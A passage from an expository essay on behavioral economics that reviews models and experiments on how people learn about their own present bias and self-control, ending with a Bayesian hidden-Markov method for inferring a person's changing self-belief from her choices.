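If she keeps using her latest plan as her forecast, including the parts she never reached, she finishes on day 3 the third time and on day 0 every time after that. By then she is following the schedule of a sophisticated person. Her finishing day changes from 6 to 0 to 3 and back to 0, even though her reward and β stay the same.

### Ali's Planner and Doer

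In the accounts example, she learns only in weeks when she has not bound herself. Ali built his model around this link between commitment and learning. In each period a person faces an activity such as exercise, which has a benefit b and a cost s that she discovers only on the day. The cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Ali divides the person into a Planner, who has no present bias and decides in advance whether to commit to the activity, and a Doer, who acts on the day if the Planner has stayed flexible. The Doer exercises only if θb is at least s, where θ is the Doer's type. A Doer with θ = 1 would exercise whenever the benefit exceeded the cost, so θ plays the same role as β. The type never changes, but the Planner does not know it.

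Suppose b = 0.8 and the Doer is either weak (θ = 0.5) or strong (θ = 0.9). On a flexible day, the weak Doer exercises with probability 0.40 and the strong one with probability 0.72. Commitment is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 to the Planner, because it forces her to exercise even when the cost is high. Ali derives in an appendix that flexibility is worth θb(b − θb/2), which is 0.24 with the weak Doer and about 0.317 with the strong one. A Planner who knew the Doer's type would commit the weak Doer and leave the strong one free.

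Write μ for the probability she gives to the strong type, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ for that probability after she has seen the Doer exercise or fail to. The long-run value of a belief μ is then

$$V(\mu)=\max\Big\{b-\tfrac12+\delta V(\mu),\;\sum_{\theta}\Pr(\theta)\Big[\theta b\big(b-\tfrac{\theta b}{2}+\delta V(\mu^+)\big)+(1-\theta b)\,\delta V(\mu^-)\Big]\Big\}$$

The first expression is the value of committing. Its μ does not change, because a committed person exercises regardless of her type. The second is the value of staying flexible, which includes the value of being able to use the evidence later. Ali proves that she commits when μ is below a threshold μ* and stays flexible when it is above.

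Suppose she starts with μ = 0.80, stays flexible and fails to exercise. The strong Doer fails with probability 0.28 and the weak one with probability 0.60, so

$$\mu^-=\frac{0.80\times0.28}{0.80\times0.28+0.20\times0.60}\approx0.65$$

A success would have raised μ to 0.88. If she considers only the current week, she stays flexible when 0.24 + 0.0768μ is at least 0.30, or when μ is above about 0.78. At 0.80 she is just above this threshold, so she commits after a single failure. From then on she exercises every week, sees nothing that could change her belief, and keeps committing. If she also counts the value of learning, with δ = 0.9, her threshold is about 0.56. She would then stay flexible after the first failure, when μ is 0.65, and commit only after a second failure lowers μ to 0.47.

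In this model, a Planner with a weak Doer can't stay overconfident forever. Suppose she stays flexible. Each week multiplies her odds on the strong type by 1.8 after a success or by 0.47 after a failure. With a weak Doer, these changes average out to no change (0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.47 ≈ 1), and by a standard theorem, positive odds that behave this way must eventually settle down. They can't settle above the threshold for committing, because she stays flexible there and every week moves them by a large factor. They therefore eventually fall below it and she commits, which is the right choice for her type. A Planner who started out 99 percent sure of being strong, and who ignored the value of learning, would need about 17 weeks on average.

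If a person's Doer is strong, the evidence favors the truth on average, but a few early failures can still push her belief below the threshold. After that she cannot discover her mistake. If she starts at 0.80 and ignores the value of learning, she ends up permanently committed with a probability of about 0.58. She may still think she is probably strong when she commits. At a 0.65 probability of being strong, she expects an average β of 0.76, but she commits because the possible loss from being weak outweighs the small gain from flexibility.

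Her self-belief stops changing once she commits, so an observer who sees ten purchases in a row has ten noisy measurements of a single belief. If he assumed a random walk, he would treat them as measurements of a changing quantity and might report a trend in her self-doubt when there was none. The belief changes again only if something takes the commitment away. If the gym's booking system fails for a week and she exercises anyway, μ rises from 0.65 to 0.77, but a Planner who ignores the value of learning would still commit at that level. A second success without commitment would raise μ to 0.86, and she would then stay flexible.

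### Commitments that leave room to fail

The trap exists because the Planner can choose only between complete freedom and complete commitment. Ali shows that a bond removes the trap. The Planner pays a sum in advance and gets a prize x back if she exercises. The Doer values the prize in full, so he now exercises when θb + x is at least s. With the weak Doer, a prize of 0.4 raises the probability of exercise to 0.80, the same as if there were no temptation. At a fair price, the bond is worth 0.32 to the Planner, which is more than she gets from full commitment. She can also still learn about the Doer's strength. A strong Doer with this prize would exercise every time, so one missed week would prove that the Doer was weak.

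Ali calls the general condition full commitment distinguishability. It concerns the types that a fully informed Planner would bind to a single action. The condition holds if, for almost any of these types and any other type, some available commitment binds the first completely but leaves the second some choice. The Planner can then restrain a Doer who needs it and still notice if the Doer is better than she feared. Without the bond, the two-type example fails the condition, since the only commitment that fully binds the weak Doer also binds the strong one. With the bond, the condition holds automatically because a fully informed Planner never binds any type completely.

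If the condition holds, the Planner's payoffs converge to what she would get if she knew θ, whatever her initial belief and however impatient she is, because the commitments that are best for her this week already produce evidence. If the condition fails, for any δ below 1 there are initial beliefs from which her payoffs may never converge to that level. Ali proves this second result for choices between two actions and for two versions of his model with a continuous choice. The loss approaches zero as δ approaches 1, because a very patient person is willing to experiment for a long time. Her payoffs can converge without her learning her exact type. She may remain unsure between two types that call for the same commitment, so she can make good decisions even if β̂ stays different from β.

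Ali gives an example in which a wider choice of commitments does harm. The benefit is 0.75, types range from 0 to 0.5, and the Planner can give the Doer either no incentive or one of at least 0.75. An informed Planner would use 0.75 for every type. This makes all types above 1/3 exercise every time and leaves lower types some freedom, so the condition holds. The harm arises when the Planner can also use a weaker incentive of 3/16, which is better for types above 5/12. A Planner who believes that her type is between 1/3 and 5/12 will still use the strong incentive, and the Doer will then exercise every time even if the true type is higher.

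Saving is a more favorable case for learning about one's self-control. A person who keeps part of her wealth in illiquid assets sets a minimum on what she saves. A habitual overspender would save only that minimum, but a more disciplined person would save more and see that she had. Ali proves that a standard model of consumption and saving satisfies the condition, and he uses this to justify assuming sophistication in that setting. The argument does not apply to a weekly task such as the accounts if the only commitment available is a guarantee. A deadline with a penalty of 5 would be a little more informative than the guarantee. With α = 1, the woman would meet the deadline with probability 0.82 if her β is 0.5 and 0.99 if it is 0.7, so each success would multiply the odds in favor of 0.7 by 1.2.

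### Failures that carry no information

In Ali's basic example, staying flexible always produces evidence about self-control. Christensen (2018), in *Time-Inconsistency, Commitment, and Learning*, studies a variant in which flexibility may produce none. The agent in this variant chooses a fee that she must pay if she does not go running. The fee is a real loss to her, whereas the incentives in Ali's general model do not in themselves reduce the Planner's payoff.

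In an invented example, running brings a runner a later benefit of 10 and causes immediate discomfort of 8 on a healthy day or 14 on a day with a headache. The two kinds of day are equally likely, and her β is either 0.7 or 0.3. Without a fee she never runs, since even 0.7 × 10 is less than 8, so she can't learn from her failures which β she has. If her β is 0.7, a fee of just over 1 for skipping a run would get her out on healthy days, and she would gain about 0.5 a day on average after subtracting the fees she pays when she has a headache. If her β is 0.3, she would pay the fee every day and lose about 1 each time.

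If she gives the two values equal probability and has two days ahead of her, she loses 0.25 on average by trying the fee on the first day and can expect to gain only 0.125 on the second. She gives up, and her belief stops changing even though she has made no commitment. An observer may therefore think that someone who never runs and never commits is naive, when she has become too doubtful to try.

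Evidence can also fail to reveal her self-control when she is unsure about the task as well. In another of Ali's examples, the cost of exercise may be higher than usual. With the numbers above, costs lie either between 0 and 1 or between 0.32 and 1.32. A strong Doer facing the high costs exercises with probability 0.40, the same as a weak Doer facing the ordinary ones. If the Doer is weak, the costs are ordinary, and the Planner never learns the cost of a session, her exercise record will eventually rule out the other two combinations, but the odds between "weak with ordinary costs" and "strong with high costs" will never change.

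If she began with a probability of 0.8 on being strong and an independent probability of 0.2 on high costs, the two explanations remain equally likely. This meets Ali's condition for lasting undercommitment, which requires only that the high-cost explanation have a probability above 0.3125. She stays flexible indefinitely, although she would eventually commit if she learned either her type or the costs. Her overconfidence lasts here even though she has made no error of reasoning. It disappears if informative signals about the costs keep arriving, even late ones, so Ali expects it to fade slowly but not to be permanent. Other economists have proposed that people misattribute their failures more systematically, by holding on to a mistaken view of themselves and adjusting their other beliefs to fit.

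### Learning only by choice

All of these learners revise their beliefs automatically whenever the evidence allows. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, drop this assumption. Their agent gives probability q to being time-consistent in the future, and she keeps this belief until she chooses to reflect:

$$q_{t+1}=\begin{cases}q_t & \text{if she does not reflect in period } t\\[2pt] 1 \text{ or } 0 & \text{if she does, according to her true type}\end{cases}$$

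The agent learns the truth by reflecting, but this takes a whole period in which she cannot work on the task, and it may also have a cost m. She has no way to commit herself in advance.

In the main example, reflection is free and the agent must reflect before she can start the task. The task costs 1 and brings slightly more than 1.5 a period later, and a time-inconsistent agent discounts a delay of t periods by a factor of 1/(1 + t/2). If she reflects now and does the task next period, the task is worth −2/3 + 3/4 = 1/12 to her today. If she does both one period later, it is worth −1/2 + 3/5 = 1/10, so she would like to reflect next period. She might put it off again, but she believes that a time-consistent future self would reflect at once. If q is the probability she gives to being time-consistent, waiting is therefore worth at least q/10 to her, while reflecting now is worth at most q/12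 + (1 − q)/10. She waits whenever q is above 6/7.

One period later, she faces the same comparison with the same q. If there is a final date, she reflects just in time to do the task on that date. If there is no final date, she may never reflect and never do the task, and this happens in every equilibrium when q is close enough to 1.

The result depends on the shape of the discount curve. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, β applies equally to the next period and the one after it, so today she doesn't prefer the later one. She therefore has no reason to delay reflection if it is free. A positive cost can still give her a reason, because she bears it immediately. If doing the task next period is worth 3 to her today, β is 0.5, q is 0.9 and δ is close to 1, a cost of about 0.55 is enough to support an equilibrium in which she never reflects.

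The agent in Christensen and Murooka's model also learns nothing from her own delay. A time-consistent person in her position would have reflected in the first period, so a Bayesian who had waited even once would know she was not time-consistent. Christensen and Murooka defend the assumption by arguing that people need time and deliberate effort to change their view of themselves, and they connect it with research on beliefs that people value for their own sake. It is still a strong assumption, because the evidence she ignores is conclusive and she already has it. The problem also depends on her being unable to commit, since she would bind herself today to reflect at a later date if she could.

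These differences reverse the direction of the lasting error. A person in Ali's basic model may remain too doubtful of her self-control and commit too much, whereas one in Christensen and Murooka's model remains too confident and does nothing. In Christensen and Murooka's example, a time-inconsistent person can choose between university and an apprenticeship. She would be better off taking the apprenticeship now, but she expects to be someone who will go to university next year, so she starts neither.

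They also claim that someone who is unsure of both her ability and her self-control may investigate her ability, though she would be better off not doing so, and neglect to investigate her self-control. But the conditions they state for this cannot all hold. She would have to prefer the earlier date for the task at her average expected ability and the later date if her ability turned out to be high. Under their discount functions, a larger benefit never makes the later date more attractive relative to the earlier one.

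### Whether she foresees the change

Ali's two kinds of Planner, one who considers only the current week and one who looks ahead, revise their beliefs by the same formula. They differ in whether they expect to revise them, and a modeler has to decide this separately from the transition rule. Let p be her belief about her β today and p′ the belief she will hold after the next piece of evidence. In the planner model, the value of an action becomes

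$$\text{unforeseen: } U(s,a)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s';p)]\qquad\quad \text{foreseen: } U(s,a)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s';p')]$$

In the unforeseen version, the agent plans as if her current belief about her self-control were permanent, and is surprised when it changes. O'Donoghue and Rabin make this assumption within a single episode, and the unforeseen version extends it to several. In the foreseen version, her belief is part of the state, and the observer has to solve her planning problem for every belief she might come to hold.

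An observer can draw different conclusions from the same action under the two versions. With b = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, a Planner whose μ is between 0.56 and 0.78 commits if she ignores future learning and stays flexible if she foresees it. An observer who wrongly assumes that she ignores it will infer from a flexible week that μ is at least 0.78. Ali makes a related point about people who are slow to cancel gym memberships. Other economists had attributed the delay to partial naivete, but a patient person who is still learning about herself also has a reason to wait. Ali considers the two explanations hard to tell apart from early choices alone.

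If a Bayesian Planner foresees how her belief could change, the transition rule must also keep her expected future belief equal to her current one. At μ = 0.80, she expects a success with probability 0.656, which would raise μ to 0.88, and a failure with probability 0.344, which would lower it to 0.65, so the average is still 0.80. If she expected to become more doubtful, she would already be more doubtful. An observer who knows that the Doer is weak expects μ to fall to 0.74 on average. A model can therefore include a switch from β̂ = 1 to an aware state, but a naive person can't foresee it, because she is certain that there is nothing to learn.

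Christensen and Murooka's agent is in between. She foresees that she will learn about herself, but is too optimistic about how soon. Experiments suggest that people can also underestimate how much they will learn.

Foresight causes another difficulty when people learn about themselves from their own actions. If the woman knows that she will draw conclusions next week from what she does this Wednesday, she has a reason to do the accounts just to make a good impression on her future self. Ali cites this self-signaling motive, along with the fact that quasi-hyperbolic models often have several solutions, as a reason for using a Doer who never looks ahead. A modeler who keeps β and wants the person to foresee her own learning has to include the motive or rule it out by assumption.

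## Evidence on how people revise beliefs about their self-control

Under a Bayesian transition rule, a person lowers her opinion of her self-control after each failure by as much as the evidence warrants. *Learning about One's Self* (Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, 2019) tested whether people do this. Its 187 participants in Munich forecast how much of an unpleasant task they would do, worked on it, and then made a new forecast for a second session.

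### Two work sessions and two forecasts

After a practice session in a laboratory, participants had two online work sessions about a week apart and could complete up to 40 screens in each. They dragged sliders to set positions, though about half counted zeroes in tables at the second session instead. A screen of sliders took about three and a half minutes. The first five screens paid 5 euros, and the rate declined until the last five paid 10 cents. Participants received the money by bank transfer a few days after the experiment, so the reward came later than the effort. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann defined high effort as at least 20 screens, or more than an hour of work.

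About five days before each session, participants chose how many screens they would commit to, and this choice had a 5 percent chance of taking effect. Those whose commitments did not take effect forecast their own effort and could win a small prize for accuracy. Before the first session, each divided 100 points among the four possible combinations of high and low effort at the two sessions. Before the second, each gave a new probability of high effort at that session. The analysis covers 168 people and excludes the 19 whose commitments took effect, since they could no longer choose freely.

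| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to high effort a few days before | 70.2% | 58.3% |
| Mean forecast of high effort a few days before | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Put in high effort | 53.6% | 43.5% |

Participants worked less than they had wanted to and foresaw only part of the shortfall, a pattern called partial naivete. Before the first session, they estimated, on average, a 61.4 percent chance that they would put in high effort at the second. After the first session, their mean estimate fell to 53.7 percent. At the second session, 73 of the 168 participants (43.5 percent) put in high effort.

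Was that revision the right size? Of the 73 people who worked hard at the second session, 66 had also worked hard at the first, compared with 24 of the other 95. High effort at the first session therefore multiplies the odds of high effort at the second by (66/73)/(24/95), or about 3.6. Low effort multiplies them by about 0.13. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann applied these factors to the average starting belief of 61.4 percent:

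$$\frac{0.614}{0.386}\times 3.58\approx 5.7\qquad\qquad \frac{0.614}{0.386}\times 0.128\approx 0.20$$

These odds correspond to probabilities of 85.0 percent after high effort and 16.9 percent after low effort. Participants' mean forecasts were 83.6 and 19.2 percent, neither significantly different from the benchmark. The true rates were 73.3 and 9.0 percent, so participants were still overconfident, but a Bayesian who started from the same inflated belief would have been too.

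The benchmark applies to the average participant, and it exaggerates how much individuals changed their minds because people who put in low effort had been less confident from the start. Among the 152 participants whose forecasts allow the comparison, the mean forecast fell from 37.3 to 17.8 percent for those who put in low effort and rose from 79.4 to 83.8 percent for those who put in high effort. As a rough guide, a failure reduced the forecast odds of high effort to a little over a third of their earlier value, and a success raised them by about a third. Under a random walk that ignored behavior, the two groups' forecasts would not have moved apart this way. The transition rule therefore needs to depend on what the person did and to allow a larger step after a failure than after a success.

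The first set of forecasts also shows what participants expected to learn, because the way a person divides 100 points among the four combinations implies what she would believe about the second session after either outcome of the first. Participants who went on to put in low effort had implied that this outcome would lower their forecast by 7.7 points, to 29.6 percent. It actually fell by 19.5 points. Measured by the chance of winning the accuracy prize, participants' forecasts improved about eight times as much as they had expected. People therefore anticipate some of their learning, but so little that the unforeseen version of the planner model describes them better than the foreseen one.

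### Weaker self-control or a worse task

A participant can lower her forecast without lowering β̂, her belief about her own self-control. For example, she will forecast less work next time if the sliders turn out to be more tedious than she expected.

The 2019 paper argues that participants did learn about present bias. With experience, their forecasts tracked their eventual effort more closely at any given level of commitment. In a regression of forecasts on effort and commitment, the coefficient on effort rose from 0.07 to 0.20, while the coefficient on commitment stayed at about 0.65.

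The averages in the table suggest that participants did not come to think less of their self-control. If they had, they should have expected to fall further short of their commitments. The shortfall they expected, measured as commitments minus forecasts, instead went from 6.3 percentage points to 4.6 between the sessions, because commitments to high effort fell by 12 points, slightly more than forecasts did. The actual shortfall went from 16.6 points to 14.8. Participants also did not get better at predicting their effort in the next session. Their forecasts were 10.3 points too high before the first session and 10.2 points too high before the second, because effort declined by about as much as the forecasts.

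The published version of *Learning About One's Self* (2022) keeps the main conclusions that participants update without bias and underestimate how much they will learn. But Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2024), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, report that the 2022 paper contains strong evidence of learning about the cost of effort and weaker evidence of learning about present bias. An observer who attributed the whole fall from 61.4 to 53.7 percent to a fall in β̂ would probably overstate how fast β̂ changes.

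The published version also concludes that updating of this kind would eliminate naivete in the long run. Only one observed change in beliefs supports this conclusion, although the arithmetic is plausible. The first session reduced the error in forecasts of the second from 17.9 points to 10.2. If each further session reduced the error by the same proportion, the error would be about one point after five sessions. But adults have had far more than five occasions to learn about their self-control, and these participants were still overconfident when the study began.

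### Experienced borrowers and experienced workers

Payday loans are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday, when many people borrow again. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman (2022) asked clients of a large payday lender how likely they were to take another loan, and compared the answers with what the clients did. The least experienced quarter of clients underestimated their future borrowing, while the rest were right on average.

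Allcott and colleagues also offered borrowers a reward for staying out of debt and asked how much this offer was worth to them. Someone who expects to borrow more than she would like should value the offer above the money she expects to earn from it, because it also helps her borrow less. The researchers used the forecasts and these valuations to estimate β and β̂. Heidhues and colleagues report these estimates as 0.73 for β and 0.92 for β̂ among inexperienced borrowers, and 0.86 for both among experienced borrowers.

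The gap between β̂ and β closes in the experienced group mainly because the estimate of β is 0.13 higher, while β̂ is only 0.06 lower. This is usually interpreted as borrowers starting out partially naive and becoming sophisticated, but discovering a fixed bias would not explain the higher β. The two groups also consist of different people, so the experienced group may be missing borrowers with weak self-control who recognized it early and stopped borrowing.

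*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a roughly year-long experiment with full-time data-entry workers in India. Workers could choose a contract that cut their pay if they missed a target and paid nothing extra if they reached it. Some workers chose this contract, and offering the choice raised output. Output also rose as payday approached, as present bias predicts. The contracts raised output most among the workers who responded most to payday, and this correlation grew with experience.

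If workers with weak self-control gradually recognized it, they would make better use of the contracts and the correlation would grow over time. A change only in their beliefs about the work could explain better forecasts, but it would not easily explain greater use of commitment. However, the workers also had a year to learn how the contracts worked and how much they could produce, and either could have strengthened the correlation.

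### Correct forecasts from a wrong self-belief

Ali objected that a person who holds β̂ with certainty might see it contradicted in every period. In Heidhues and colleagues' account, she avoids the contradiction by keeping her belief about her self-control and changing her beliefs about something else to explain her behavior.

Suppose that the woman with the accounts also watches television in the evening. Her enjoyment has a lasting part, Θ, and a temporary part, ε, which depends on her mood and what is on. Before she decides how long to watch, she receives a signal s = Θ + ε. An hour's appeal that evening is φ = lΘ + (1 − l)s, where l is a weight between 0 and 1. Watching for a hours also costs her κa later, in lost sleep. She chooses a to maximize

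$$u(a)+\varphi a-\beta\kappa a$$

where u captures how each further hour becomes less enjoyable. When she thinks about past or future evenings, however, she uses β̂ in place of β. She doesn't know Θ and has to infer it. The model adds two assumptions: she never doubts β̂, and she later remembers how long she watched but not the signal that led her to do so.

Let $u(a)=-a^2/2$, Θ = 5, κ = 4 and l = 1/2, with a β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.75. On an average evening she would like, in advance, to watch for 5 − 4 = 1 hour. If her first estimate of Θ is correct, she expects to watch for 5 − 0.75 × 4 = 2 hours but watches for 3. Since she is sure of her β̂, she concludes that the evening must have been unusually tempting. Working backwards from 3 hours, she infers a signal of 7 instead of 5, so she raises her estimate of how much she enjoys television. This makes her watch more, but the signal she infers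 averages 7 whatever her current estimate, so the estimate settles at 7. From then on, she expects to watch for 7 − 0.75 × 4 = 4 hours, and that is how long she watches.

In general, her estimate settles at

$$\tilde\theta=\Theta+\frac{(\hat\beta-\beta)\,\kappa}{1-l}$$

so the error grows with her naivete and with the later harm. Heidhues and colleagues call such a resting point a self-observation equilibrium. Write $\pi_{\tilde\theta}(s)$ for what she does after signal s when she believes that the lasting part is $\tilde\theta$, and $\tilde\pi_{\tilde\theta}(s)$ for what she thinks she would do. After action a, she infers that the signal was $\tilde\pi_{\tilde\theta}^{-1}(a)$. If f is the probability density of ε, the belief $\tilde\theta$ is an equilibrium when

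$$\tilde\theta=\arg\max_z\;\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\log f\big(\tilde\pi_{\tilde\theta}^{-1}(\pi_{\tilde\theta}(\Theta+\varepsilon))-z\big)\Big]$$

When she acts on the belief and uses it to interpret her actions, no other value explains the inferred signals better. Heidhues and colleagues prove that beliefs in this model converge to a value with this property. In the television example, she correctly predicts the whole distribution of her viewing hours, including the average, so her record gives her no reason to doubt herself.

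The false estimate makes her behavior worse. If she knew her β, she would watch for 3 hours instead of 4. Heidhues and colleagues show that this kind of naivete always makes a person worse off when the lasting and temporary parts push her choice in the same direction, as they usually do when she is deciding how much of something to do. The effect can reverse when she is deciding when to do it. In an example from the 2025 revision of *Misinterpreting Yourself*, a person who keeps putting off work concludes that he is generally very busy. He therefore thinks he has more time than usual on an ordinary day, and he may do as much work as someone without present bias.

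Because the woman's forecasts are now correct, an observer using inverse planning may wrongly conclude that she is sophisticated. The observer would then set β equal to β̂ and infer a β of 0.75 and an enjoyment of 7. Both values are wrong, even though she would agree with them.

The result depends on her forgetting the reasons for her choices. If she remembered how appealing each evening had been, she would learn that Θ is 5. Heidhues and colleagues also describe a version in which she feels drawn to the television but never knows why, and her beliefs settle at the same point. They admit that people are not completely certain about β̂, since they do revise such beliefs, but defend the assumption as a simple way to represent a bias that experience removes slowly, if at all.

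### Comparing the two accounts

The amount a person would pay to restrain herself can separate the two accounts even when her forecasts cannot. At the viewing time she expects, she thinks that one hour less would be worth (1 − β̂)κ to her. In the example this is 1, both before and after her estimate of Θ changes, because it depends only on β̂ and κ. If she had instead learned that her β was 0.5, the value would have risen to 2. (The true value of a small reduction from 4 hours is 3 per hour, since she also overrates the television.)

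Heidhues and colleagues use this to reinterpret the payday data. If borrowers learn their true bias, β̂ should fall to β, and the estimates of both for experienced borrowers should be near 0.73. If borrowers keep their β̂ and change their beliefs about how much they need the money, an economist who takes good forecasts as a sign of sophistication will estimate both at 0.92. The actual estimate, 0.86, lies between these predictions and is closer to the second. If experienced and inexperienced borrowers have the same true β and differ only in experience, β̂ has moved about a third of the way from 0.92 to 0.73, and changed beliefs about money could account for the rest of the improvement in forecasts. Allcott and colleagues suggest instead that borrowers were sophisticated all along and learned only how painful repayment is.

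A change in incentives separates true learning from misattribution more directly. Suppose the later harm of an hour of television rises from 4 to 5. The woman who blames the television expects to watch 0.75 hours less, because she weighs the extra harm by β̂. She cuts back by only 0.5 hours, because at the moment of choice she weighs it by β. She explains the shortfall by deciding that television is even more enjoyable than she thought, and her viewing rises from 3.5 hours to 3.75. A woman who had learned her true β would predict the 0.5-hour reduction and stick to it. In the payday study, experienced borrowers overestimated how much a reward would reduce their borrowing, much as inexperienced ones did. This is the strongest evidence for misattribution, since people who understood their bias should not have made that mistake.

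Misattribution also predicts that what a person learns in one setting will not help her in the next. Someone who blames a particular diet for her failure will expect the next one to work. Heidhues and colleagues argue that this explains why people predict their own behavior well in some familiar settings but remain naive in most unfamiliar ones. The Munich experiment gives this idea only limited support. Forecasts averaged 0.8 points below the Bayesian benchmark among participants who switched from sliders to counting zeroes and 4.1 points above it among those who stayed with the sliders, and the difference was not significant. Participants who switched did carry over what they had learned to the new task. However, both tasks were tedious screen work for the same pay, so a participant who had decided that she hated such work would have carried that belief over too.

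A change of setting may also correct the error if the person has some doubt about herself. *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019) studies people who blame failures partly on their circumstances. A naive person who does this has a reason to change them, and when she fails again, she can see that they were not the main cause. The woman with the television is too certain of her β̂ to draw that conclusion.

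Evidence from smokers offers weaker support for misattribution. Smokers are more likely than former smokers to say that smoking helps them concentrate or relax, and they also tend to believe that other activities are just as risky. Either belief alone could simply be a reason some people smoke. But people who hold one are more likely to hold the other, and Heidhues and colleagues point out that their model predicts this correlation if smokers differ in naivete. A general wish to defend the habit would also produce it.

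The workers' growing correlation supports true learning. Under pure misattribution, a person's β̂ does not change, so her demand for commitment should not rise with experience. The Munich participants' failure to foresee how much they would learn supports neither account, and Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain it.

### When believed payoffs rise before an exam

Beliefs about payoffs can also change in ways that help a person control herself. Bönisch, König and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs as a Means of Self-Control?*, surveyed first-year economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin in six waves. From the second wave on, they asked students what score they would expect if they studied for 20 hours in the last two weeks before the exam, and if they studied for 40. The difference between the two answers is the return a student expects from the extra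 20 hours.

Students took the same exam on one of two dates about seven weeks apart, so each group could serve as a comparison for the other. The main sample contains 84 of the 214 students who began the survey, 60 with the earlier date and 24 with the later one. The comparison group believed the return was about 15 percentage points on average. Students just about to take their own exam believed it was about 3 points higher, a difference of about 20 percent that largely disappeared after the exam. The estimates have the expected sign for each date but are statistically significant only when Bönisch and colleagues pool the two.

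Bönisch and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which an unconscious planner exaggerates the return to study in order to offset the student's present bias. Let R₀ be the undistorted belief, w the discounted weight that the student gives the later grade when she chooses her effort, and γ the mental cost of distortion. The belief the planner chooses is

$$\hat R=R_0\left(1+\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\cdot\frac{w^2}{w^2+\gamma}\right)$$

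The weight w is largest just before the exam and drops to zero afterwards, so the belief rises and then returns to R₀. If distorting the belief carries no penalty, the belief rises to R₀/β before the exam. A student with β = 0.8 would then overestimate the return by 25 percent and study as much as someone without present bias.

Misattribution predicts the opposite over the long run. A student who keeps studying less than she planned, and who blames the payoffs for it, should come to think that studying is less useful or more unpleasant than it is. Her view of studying could improve temporarily before each exam and still worsen slowly over many exams, but the survey covers only one exam and can't show the slower change.

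The students also overestimated how much they would study. Those with the earlier exam predicted 43.3 hours for the final two weeks and later reported 38.7. The later group predicted 42.7 and reported 37.4. Because the survey did not follow students over repeated exams, these figures show naivete but not how experience changes it. The survey also suggests that believed payoffs may rise and fall within a single episode, which matters for modeling. In the model, study effort is proportional to β times the believed return, so an observer who sees only effort cannot distinguish a 20 percent rise in that return from a 20 percent rise in β.

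### How much of a failure she blames on herself

Bayes' rule can account for both true learning and misattribution, depending on what the person is unsure about before she fails. Suppose the woman with the accounts thinks her β is either 0.5 or 0.7 and the work costs her either 6 or 8. The later benefit is 10. She gives the higher β and the lower cost a probability of 0.8 each, and treats the two as independent. Her choice noise is α = 1, and she never finds out the cost directly. The table compares her with a woman who is sure of the cost and another who is sure of her own β.

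| What she is unsure about | Belief | At the start | After one failure | After five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only β | Probability that β is 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| β and the cost | Probability that β is 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Only the cost | Probability that the cost is 8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

The first row continues the earlier example in which she knew her own reward. The woman in the last row never changes her β̂ and ends up nearly certain that the work is worse than she thought. The woman in the middle row attributes her failures partly to weak self-control and partly to the work, so her β̂ falls much more slowly than in the first row, even though she interprets every failure correctly. After five failures, she still assigns a probability of 0.35 to having the stronger self-control.

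The evidence fits the middle row better than the other two. The Munich participants revised their forecasts quickly, but much of the revision may have concerned the task rather than their self-control. The payday estimates are consistent with a β̂ that falls part of the way toward β while borrowers also change their minds about money. A transition rule for β̂ should therefore depend on the agent's actions and allow slower learning when the task is new to her, and the model needs a separate variable for her beliefs about the task's payoffs. None of these studies measured β̂ and believed payoffs in the same people before and after a failure, so how people divide the blame between self-control and payoffs remains an assumption. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a real-effort experiment to estimate present bias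 and sophistication jointly. Repeating such measurements after each work session, and asking participants how unpleasant they expect the next one to be, would provide the missing data.

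## Inferring the path of the self-belief together with the reward

Even with a transition rule, an observer of the woman with the accounts must infer how confident she was at the start, how far her belief has moved since, and how much she values having the accounts done, all from one record of fees paid and Wednesdays missed. The parts of this calculation already exist separately, and combining them takes little new mathematics.

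### The joint model

Write $a_t$ for everything she does in episode t, including whether she buys a commitment and whether she does the accounts. The observer wants the probability of each combination of reward, β, α and path of self-beliefs, given her actions in T episodes. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(R,\beta,\alpha,\hat\beta_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T})\propto P(R)\,P(\beta)\,P(\alpha)\,P(\hat\beta_1\mid\beta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid R,\beta,\alpha,\hat\beta_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(\hat\beta_{t+1}\mid\hat\beta_t,a_t,R,\alpha)$$

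The terms before the products are priors. People tend to start out overconfident, as the Munich participants did, so the prior on the initial self-belief depends on β and should have most of its mass between β and 1. The first product contains the planner model's probability for each episode's actions, and the second contains the transition rule. A Bayesian learner's transition rule uses $a_t$, R and α, while a random walk would ignore all three. If her self-belief is a distribution over β, that distribution replaces $\hat\beta_t$.

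The reward, β and α have no subscript because they stay constant in this version of the model, so only the self-belief can explain a lasting change in her behavior.

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses nearly the same formula for an observer who infers a fixed goal and a path of beliefs from softmax choices. Those beliefs are about the state of the world, and each depends only on the state at that moment. But a belief about one's own self-control has to carry over from week to week, so the transition term above includes the previous belief and the previous actions.

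### From the model to an answer

Even with only two possible self-beliefs, a year of weekly episodes has $2^{52}$ possible paths. The observer can avoid listing them, because under the transition rule the next belief depends on the past only through the current belief and the latest actions. The procedure is a standard one for hidden Markov models, with the planner model supplying the likelihood:

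1. List the hypotheses H = (R, β, α), give each a prior weight w(H), and choose a grid of values for β̂.
2. For each H and each grid value j, solve the planning problem and store $L_t(j)$, the probability of the actions she took in episode t.
3. Predict. Use the transition rule T to turn last episode's probabilities into this episode's: $f^-_t(j)=\sum_i f_{t-1}(i)\,T(i\to j\mid a_{t-1},H)$. In the first episode, use the prior on $\hat\beta_1$.
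4. Weight each $f^-_t(j)$ by $L_t(j)$.
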